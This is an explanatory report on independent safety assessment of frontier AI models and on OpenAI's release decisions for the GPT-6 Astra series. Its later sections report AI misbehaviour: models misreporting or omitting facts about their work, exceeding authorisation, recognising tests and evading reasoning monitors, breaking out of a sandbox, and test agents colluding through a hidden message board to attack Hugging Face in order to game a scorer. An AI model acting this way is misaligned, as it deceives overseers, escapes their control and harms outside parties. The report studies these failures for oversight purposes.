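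Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial money. An assessor paid from a shared fund would depend less on pleasing any one company. But the forum is an industry body, so the fund would also need rules to stop its contributors from jointly favoring lenient assessors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also addresses how assessors are chosen, treating the selection of qualified assessors as one step in distributing such a fund.

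### Access and time

An assessor with black-box access can only send requests to a model and read its answers. An assessor with white-box access can also examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the model's written reasoning or information about which safeguard blocked a request. Earlier research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found black-box access insufficient for many rigorous audits.

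Developers have sometimes given assessors more extensive access. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have been able to read OpenAI models' reasoning in their evaluations. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that assessors of o3, an earlier model, had received both early versions and the final launch candidates.

Even generous access is of limited use if assessors have too little time. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was not enough to draw a substantial conclusion about the model's alignment. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. On the original schedule, they would have had to write their report from incomplete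 records.

### Confidentiality and time for repairs

Until recently, OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing research based on their work, according to excerpts the company published in November 2025. The contracts also classed the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An assessor who found a serious weakness shortly before a launch would therefore have needed OpenAI's consent to warn the public. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors, including METR and Apollo, did publish reports after such reviews.

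Developers have reasons for secrecy. A report on how to defeat a safeguard could help attackers, and details of training methods or computing power could help competitors. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that assessors working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. The companies have discussed having employees observe these assessors and barring the assessors from working at another developer at the same time.

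Assessors can themselves reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Measures like these weaken the argument for having company staff watch assessors work. Having staff watch could make employees less willing to talk to the assessors.

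Deciding what to redact is harder when information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Details of a training method, for example, may show whether it rewarded a model for deceiving people. If the developer alone decides what to redact, it can hide the most important evidence and plausibly cite trade secrecy. Letting the assessor say publicly that a redaction weakened its conclusions, without revealing the secret, seems a fair compromise.

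The case for giving a developer time to fix a jailbreak before it is published depends on whether people can already use the model. If the jailbreak works on a released product, publishing it before the fix puts people in danger. If the model is unreleased, the developer can take all the time it needs by postponing the launch. Some delay in publishing can still be justified, because the same jailbreak may work on older models that people are using. But if the developer releases the new model while the finding is still secret, the secrecy has done more to keep the launch on schedule than to protect users.

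### AEF-1, SecureBio's principles and OpenAI's document

Assessors and developers have both tried to write down fair terms for assessments. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. METR (*Careers*) and SecureBio both helped develop its assessment standard, AEF-1. SecureBio explains in its own principles how it applies the standard and adds further commitments.

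OpenAI published its terms on 22 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that the document sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. One area is the safety case, where OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the case's conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. Another is the complete set of safeguards, which assessors would attack with grey-box access to test whether it withstands jailbreaks and prevents the model from adding to people's abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

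| Point | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | SecureBio's own practice | OpenAI's document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and time | Assessors need sufficient access and resources | Requests the version closest to release and one without safety filters or safety training, and reports how long it had access | Both sides agree on scope and access before testing |
| Money and conflicts | Assessors minimise conflicts of interest | Takes money for costs on some projects, never depending on results, and discloses it | Assessors disclose conflicts |
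| Methods and conclusions | Assessors keep their analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the writing of its public reports | Assessors control their findings |
| Publication | Assessors describe methods and results transparently | Publishes its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate | The developer gets time to fix problems first |
| Sensitive information | Assessors protect it | Lets developers identify confidential information but not remove unfavourable results | The developer may request redactions |

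The three largely agree on principle but differ in their practical terms. SecureBio commits to stating publicly when its access was insufficient and to saying whether redactions affect its conclusions. It shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential information, but it doesn't promise them time to fix problems. Any such period needs a deadline, because otherwise a slow developer could delay a finding indefinitely.

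SecureBio also protects its tests from the developers it assesses. It keeps some tasks entirely private, forbids companies from training on any of its tests, and reports only overall scores so that a company can't improve on particular questions. Release evaluations need these precautions, and an outside organisation is better placed than a developer to take them.

Neither AEF-1 nor SecureBio's principles can help an assessor that a company doesn't invite. SecureBio can decline an assessment if there aren't enough protections against harmful use of its tests, and it can publish an unfavourable report, but it can't hold back a release. OpenAI goes further towards an outside check by asking assessors to judge its safety cases, because these contain its argument for going ahead. But if an assessor finds the argument inadequate, OpenAI's leaders still decide what to do.

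### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An assessor inside the company could follow a model's development for months and ask staff about decisions that test results would not show. Both companies later signed a voluntary White House accord that also calls for outside evaluators.

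In negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions, among them independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

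*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends an agreement that covers access, security, independence and legal protection. It also proposes rotating the evaluators, because people who work alongside a company's staff for long enough may come to share its views. The paper accepts that developers may need to log activity or restrict copying, but warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment.

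Anthropic announced its first employee-level arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff members received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on risks, incidents or company practices, though it can require redactions in narrow categories it set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may comment publicly on whether those redactions were justified.

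This is a large change for METR, which once had only informal arrangements with developers. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a METR statement that it had piloted some evaluations before release and received computing credits from companies, but did not yet have formal commitments of access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic now works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, who can't see its work.

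Anthropic gives other assessors less freedom. It has three tiers of access, and METR is the only assessor in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions, while those in the lowest tier have a narrow task and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This arrangement seems to conflict with SecureBio's own principle that developers can't suppress unfavourable findings. SecureBio wrote that principle for assessments of models, not reviews of reports, but readers would care about it equally in both cases. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

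In September, Anthropic announced Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first choice of embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. The open letter argued against using firms with other significant business ties to the developer. Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators include economic and operational independence, which Accenture does not appear to have. Faculty may still do competent work, but a favourable report from it should carry less weight than one from an assessor without those ties.

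Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a regulator that can compel a bank to act, whereas METR works at Anthropic because the company agreed to it. METR can tell the public that a release looks unsafe, which would embarrass Anthropic and perhaps cost it money, but it can't forbid the release.

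OpenAI's pledge took longer to produce results. In October, the company fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors, and embedded evaluation depends on those conversations.

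On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone could detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
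- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Some of the remaining limits in Apollo's terms are narrow but could matter a lot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but readers would still not know what the employee had said. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but these would be much less useful under such a restriction.

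thezvi welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. The criticism seems right if "employee-level access" means what an ordinary employee would understand by it, although OpenAI presents these agreements only as a first phase.

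An assessment's usefulness for release decisions depends as much on what it covers as on the access assessors get. OpenAI has focused these first assessments on models in training and internal use. They may reveal dangerous behaviour before the public gets a model, but they won't show how well the finished product resists misuse. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.

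### Voluntary testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are in a stronger position than most assessors. They don't need fees from developers, and as government bodies they can draw on expertise that private assessors may lack, including in classified subjects. But their pre-release tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have relied on the companies' cooperation, so government assessors can lose access too.

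In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute in-depth access and did custom work to support deeper testing. The two organizations intended the work to improve the safeguards continuously and did not tie it to any one launch. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it resembles a research evaluation more than a release requirement, because no particular release has to wait for the results.

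Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the two security flaws that CAISI had used to attack ChatGPT agent. This is good evidence that government testers can find problems that a developer has missed, and that a developer will act on them when the fix is quick. A problem that required months of work or a cancelled launch would be a harder test of the arrangement.

Companies may also control whether a government sees the results. In 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing services, agreed to evaluate models for the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, the tests were voluntary and developers could choose whether to share their scores with the institute. A developer could therefore release a model without the institute knowing that it had scored badly.

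## Who decides, and how GPT-6 Astra was released

Outside assessors can warn that a model looks unsafe, but the developer decides whether to release it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints makes that decision with advice from an internal committee, and the board can overrule it. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model at a level of danger for which that version had no detailed standard.

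### How a decision moves through OpenAI

The framework covers any deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risk. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It can also include a change to an available model, such as adding a major new feature or allowing customers to train the model further. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies.

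OpenAI staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. They try to match what a capable adversary could get out of the model, so they use its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

The advisory group reads the report and can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a closer look, such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. The group considers both the scores and how sound the tests were.

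If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each. It also covers how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and the limits of the evidence. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones, with little new testing. But old evidence may not apply to a stronger model, since each answer that gets past the safeguards could be more useful to an attacker.

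The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants any further demands to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

All these recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can decide without the group's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, whose decisions are final within the group.

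This arrangement allows decisions to be made in an emergency even if a committee fails to meet, and it makes an identifiable person responsible for the remaining risk, as safety engineers recommend. But the person with perhaps the most to gain from a launch also appoints the advisers and can reject their advice. How well the arrangement works depends largely on whether the advisers are willing to give an unwelcome answer to someone who can decline to reappoint them.

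The board is the main check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require the board's approval before a launch, so the directors have to notice a problem and step in. If they step in after the launch, OpenAI can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with the model's help.

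Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish an account of its tests and its reasons for deploying the model, redacted where it considers this necessary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

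It is less clear how OpenAI now organises the people who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

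The two accounts agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, but disagree about whether a single team still exists. Specialists may well produce better evidence about their own subjects, but some risks involve more than one. For example, a model could use its hacking skills to get around the monitoring meant to stop it from helping with a biological weapon. Someone then has to assess the hacking and biological risks together, and without a single team, the advisory group would have to do more of that work.

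### What "sufficiently minimize" means

The advisory group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers how capable the model is, how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk already comes from other companies' models. The framework doesn't turn these considerations into a number, so it has no equivalent of the $20 million limit in the invented cyberattack example.

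For each safeguard, the framework requires staff to choose a way of measuring how well it works and a threshold it should reach. They make these choices for the specific deployment, and the framework contains no general figures. An appendix gives examples of evidence that could support different safety claims.

| Safety claim | Examples of evidence | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
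| Attackers can't get dangerous help from the model | Red-team success for a given amount of resources, jailbreaks found in earlier deployments, results of jailbreak bounties | How much effort a successful attack has to take |
| Monitoring stops misuse before it does too much harm | Attacks on the monitors, response times of human reviewers, time needed to fix a known jailbreak | How much misuse can happen before someone stops it |
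| People with access won't use the model to cause severe harm | A gradual release, with monitoring for abuse | How much OpenAI has to know about a customer |
| The model follows instructions that rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests in which it consistently does so | How many lapses are acceptable |

OpenAI calls these examples illustrative and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist, so a model could pass without any particular item in the table. OpenAI commits to having third parties attack the safeguards only if it considers such a test warranted and good testers are available. The advisory group can choose whether to ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

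Some flexibility makes sense, because a test of a classifier would be useless for a product that relies on identity checks, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But unless OpenAI commits to a list for each launch before the final tests begin, it can decide which evidence matters after seeing the results.

The 2025 version did correct one mistake in how OpenAI measured safeguards. The company used to rerun its capability tests with the safeguards on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every question on a biology test will score very low, even if a simple jailbreak would make it answer them all. Testing each safeguard directly better shows how it would hold up against an attacker.

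OpenAI presented the change as a tightening of the rules, promising "stronger requirements" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk in practice. But the blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the standard for models at the High level "super vague" and pointed out that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right goal at any dangerous level of capability. In other words, the phrase states the goal of safeguards but doesn't establish when OpenAI has met it.

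The criticism is mostly right, but it leaves out the requirement to set a threshold for each safeguard, which could make the standard quite demanding inside the company. Outsiders can check this only if OpenAI publishes each threshold alongside the result and says when it chose the threshold.

A December 2025 study that graded companies' safety frameworks reached a similarly poor verdict, giving OpenAI 25% for proof that its deployment measures are sufficient. The score rates a written policy, not how likely the safeguards are to work, and a company may do more or less testing than its policy promises. The grade also predates Astra's release, so it doesn't reflect the evidence OpenAI published for that model. It is still a useful warning against treating a framework as proof that the safeguards are adequate.

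OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be enough for a model at the Critical level, the most dangerous in its framework. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, and it committed to halting further development of any model that did until it had specified the safeguards.

### The procedures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports resemble the ones in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies follow the two-stage assessment and judge both stages themselves, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

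Anthropic has since let METR and SecureBio review parts of its risk reports, and they can challenge the company's argument as well as its test results. But Anthropic doesn't have to delay a release until they finish.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) said its assessments combine a systematic search for risks, a full analysis of what the model can do and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

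The advantage of an explicit determination over a collection of test results is that somebody has to commit to a conclusion. Google's "acceptable" and OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" both require that commitment, though Google's term is no more exact than OpenAI's.

### Astra on 7 August: a possible Critical model

Astra put OpenAI's procedure under pressure while the company was still revising it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments.

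OpenAI gave the public almost no evidence at this point. It described "significant advancements" in programming and cybersecurity, but it published no scores and did not identify the tests or the experts. It promised to test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations. In the meantime, it tightened its security controls and stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet them.

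OpenAI could reasonably base its decision on this thin evidence. If the warning turned out to be wrong, OpenAI would have lost some time and money on unnecessary precautions. Waiting for complete results would have left a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls. A claim that the safeguards are good enough for release needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake would mostly harm other people.

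Eleven days later, OpenAI still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary. It also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework because it needed a broader approach than the current version allowed.

### The verdict of 1 September

On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards minimized the risk of severe harm enough for it to be released. The company had spent part of that time strengthening the safeguards, and had delayed Astra's release and some of its development to do so.

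OpenAI did not mention a completed revision of the framework in this announcement. It said the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on such targets. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without authorisation.

These requirements filled part of the gap in the framework by identifying what the safeguards had to stop. They didn't establish how reliably the safeguards had to work, because "robustly" is as vague as "sufficiently". OpenAI also announced the requirements together with its conclusion that Astra had met them. If the company had published them in August, outsiders could have objected before it reached that conclusion.

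The public had far more evidence than in August. OpenAI gave benchmark results, described how its experts had watched Astra break into a browser and an operating system, and published the jailbreak and honeypot figures. The evidence that Astra was dangerous was stronger than the evidence that it was well protected, and OpenAI left most details of its safeguards for the system card.

OpenAI made both judgements itself. It mentioned external red-teaming, but reported no outside organisation's findings about Astra that day. It also said that it expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking, and that it planned to adjust them later.

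### The release on 3 September

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later and published the system card the same day. In the card, OpenAI explained how the decision had followed the framework. Staff had written an internal Safeguards Report, which the advisory group used in making its recommendation and leadership used in determining that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card includes a summary of that report, without details that OpenAI considered unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers.

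That passage confirms that the main steps took place, and in what order. It does not describe any disagreement within the group, any conditions the group attached, or what leadership would have considered insufficient, so readers can't reconstruct the reasoning behind the decision. OpenAI could publish the group's main objections and its answers to them without giving attackers instructions.

The card was more specific about the disasters that the cyber safeguards were supposed to prevent. OpenAI considered three scenarios:

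- Someone uses Astra to write an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system.
- Someone disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.
- Someone breaks into international financial systems and causes billions of dollars in damage.

For each one, OpenAI asked whether Astra reduced the skill, time, money or effort an attacker would need. It considered small groups, attackers with large resources, people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps across several accounts, and people who take over a trusted customer's account.

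This claim is much broader than the one in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which covered only novices, and it is much harder to support. Results from a red team that resembles a lone amateur may tell OpenAI little about what a government could do with stolen accounts and months to work. The published attacks on Astra's safeguards are useful evidence, but OpenAI's summary doesn't connect them to an estimate of how likely any of the three disasters remains.

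Evidence from outside groups also came out with the card. OpenAI listed the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research among those who had examined the model's alignment, and SecureBio had tested it for biological risks. Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking abilities. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successes used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

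Irregular's results alone might not have put Astra at the Critical level, which refers to attacks on well-protected systems. But OpenAI's own experts had seen the model succeed against such targets, and the company based its classification on this more worrying evidence. That counts in favour of its internal process, since a lower classification would have made the release easier to justify.

The outside organisations contributed evidence about particular abilities, behaviours and safeguards. OpenAI combined it with its own evidence and decided that this was enough to release the model. The public could not use the system card to challenge that decision beforehand, because OpenAI published the card when it released the model.

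OpenAI's limits on access were probably one of the stronger parts of the release. It first offered Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue. This reduces the number of people who could misuse those abilities, even if a classifier fails. It doesn't help against someone who gets past the safeguards on the ordinary version, so OpenAI still needed strong protection there.

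On 29 September, after the release, OpenAI added an appendix to the card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that works continuously gives a model more chances to act unwatched, so evidence from shorter conversations may not apply. Under the framework, a major new feature needs fresh consideration if it means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. The advisory group decides in ambiguous cases, which gives it considerable influence over how much testing follows a launch.

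### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and add it to ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI based this decision on how the model behaved in internal alignment tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do, without checking back for instructions. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work.

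These faults are particularly serious in a model meant to do complex work with little supervision. If an agent exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly, the user can limit the damage and be more careful next time. If it also misreports what it did, the user may not find out that anything went wrong.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned launch is some of the best evidence that its release tests can have consequences. When a company approves every model, outsiders may wonder whether its tests could ever stop a release. OpenAI gave up the launch shortly before its annual developer conference, while competing closely with Anthropic for business customers.

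Still, the case is only moderate evidence. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so OpenAI could hold back the update and keep selling a model nearly as new. Cancelling a flagship with no substitute would have cost more. Unreliable reporting is also a commercial defect, because businesses don't want an agent that misleads them about finished work. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model were dangerous to outsiders but very attractive to customers.

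The public also learned little about the standard OpenAI applied. Jain spoke of a trade-off involving safety and alignment, but the quoted remarks include no score or pass mark. OpenAI had published hundreds of results before releasing Astra, but gave only a short explanation for shelving its successor. Publishing the successor's failing results would have been especially useful, because readers could have compared a model OpenAI rejected with one it accepted.

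### GPT-6.2 Astra and the same weakness

OpenAI released its next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that the company had held back the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared the same day and covered both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes its main findings. OpenAI again placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

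On most alignment tests, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. For example, an agent might present a task as finished without mentioning that it had been unable to run one of the checks. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was similar to this.

The new model may still have been much better than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than giving a false account, and GPT-6.1 Astra had also exceeded its authorisation. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison doesn't show how much the company had reduced the fault since September. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's results, outsiders can't tell whether the new model improved enough to meet the same standard or OpenAI applied a different one.

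OpenAI also reported that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. It responded by changing which high-risk requests they refused, which thezvi describes as only a partial remedy. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting these problems plainly and with admitting that the model had reached the High level for self-improvement. But he argues that similar alignment scores amount to losing ground, since he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. His argument is plausible given the signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised more tests, although the scores alone can't confirm it. They do make "about as good as the last model" a weak reason for approving a more capable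 one.

OpenAI signed agreements with its new embedded assessors only one day before the release, too late for them to help with this decision. According to thezvi, Apollo's work will include checking whether any model has tried to work against OpenAI's intentions during internal use. Such evidence would have been relevant to both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it could inform later releases if OpenAI waits for it.

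The advisory group's role has also become less certain. The 2025 framework made the group responsible for assessing every deployment within its scope. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's safety committee. This may be loose wording in a summary that also covers research and internal use. If OpenAI meant it literally, the group's review has become optional, and the chief executive could approve a release without the framework's main internal check.

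## Gates before internal use and further training

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, its staff and test systems had been running the model for weeks. A gate at public release can't prevent harm that a model does before release. After its models attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, OpenAI added earlier gates.

### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) described the main dangers eighteen months before that attack. Staff could misuse a powerful model, the model could act against its developer's intentions during internal use, and a thief could steal the model's weights even if nobody was using it. METR wanted developers to forecast dangerous abilities before training, test for them earlier, and protect the model throughout its development.

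Company policies still focused on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk process to models the company had released and only "in some cases" to internal use. The concern with internal use was that a model might get around human oversight.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a small example of that problem. During limited use inside the company, a model built to work alone for very long periods misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public programming benchmark only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer it was working on,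 and then posted the results on GitHub.

The harm was slight, but OpenAI couldn't fully undo it, because other people had copied the model's method before the company withdrew the post. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the earlier situations, so the test covered only known failures. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

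### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began while OpenAI was running the hacking benchmark ExploitGym to find out how capable its models were and what safeguards they would need at release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking. The models also lacked the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their risky actions. OpenAI's monitors for written reasoning didn't cover these tests either.

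OpenAI was therefore relying mainly on isolation. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But many agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software and was connected to the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used it to get online. They also used it as a message board. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand without finding the flaws.

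The company had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet during training | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance |
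| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents got online again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

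Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. Resuming testing on 7 July seems to have been the most serious mistake. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the people in charge didn't yet understand that the agents were cooperating. A rule requiring them to explain the agents' behaviour before restarting might have prevented the attack.

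OpenAI blames four kinds of misbehaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. Better checks during training might have revealed the problem before the cyber test began.

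In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Their account of the motive differs somewhat from OpenAI's, which emphasises the search for solutions online. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Many agents could already produce the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

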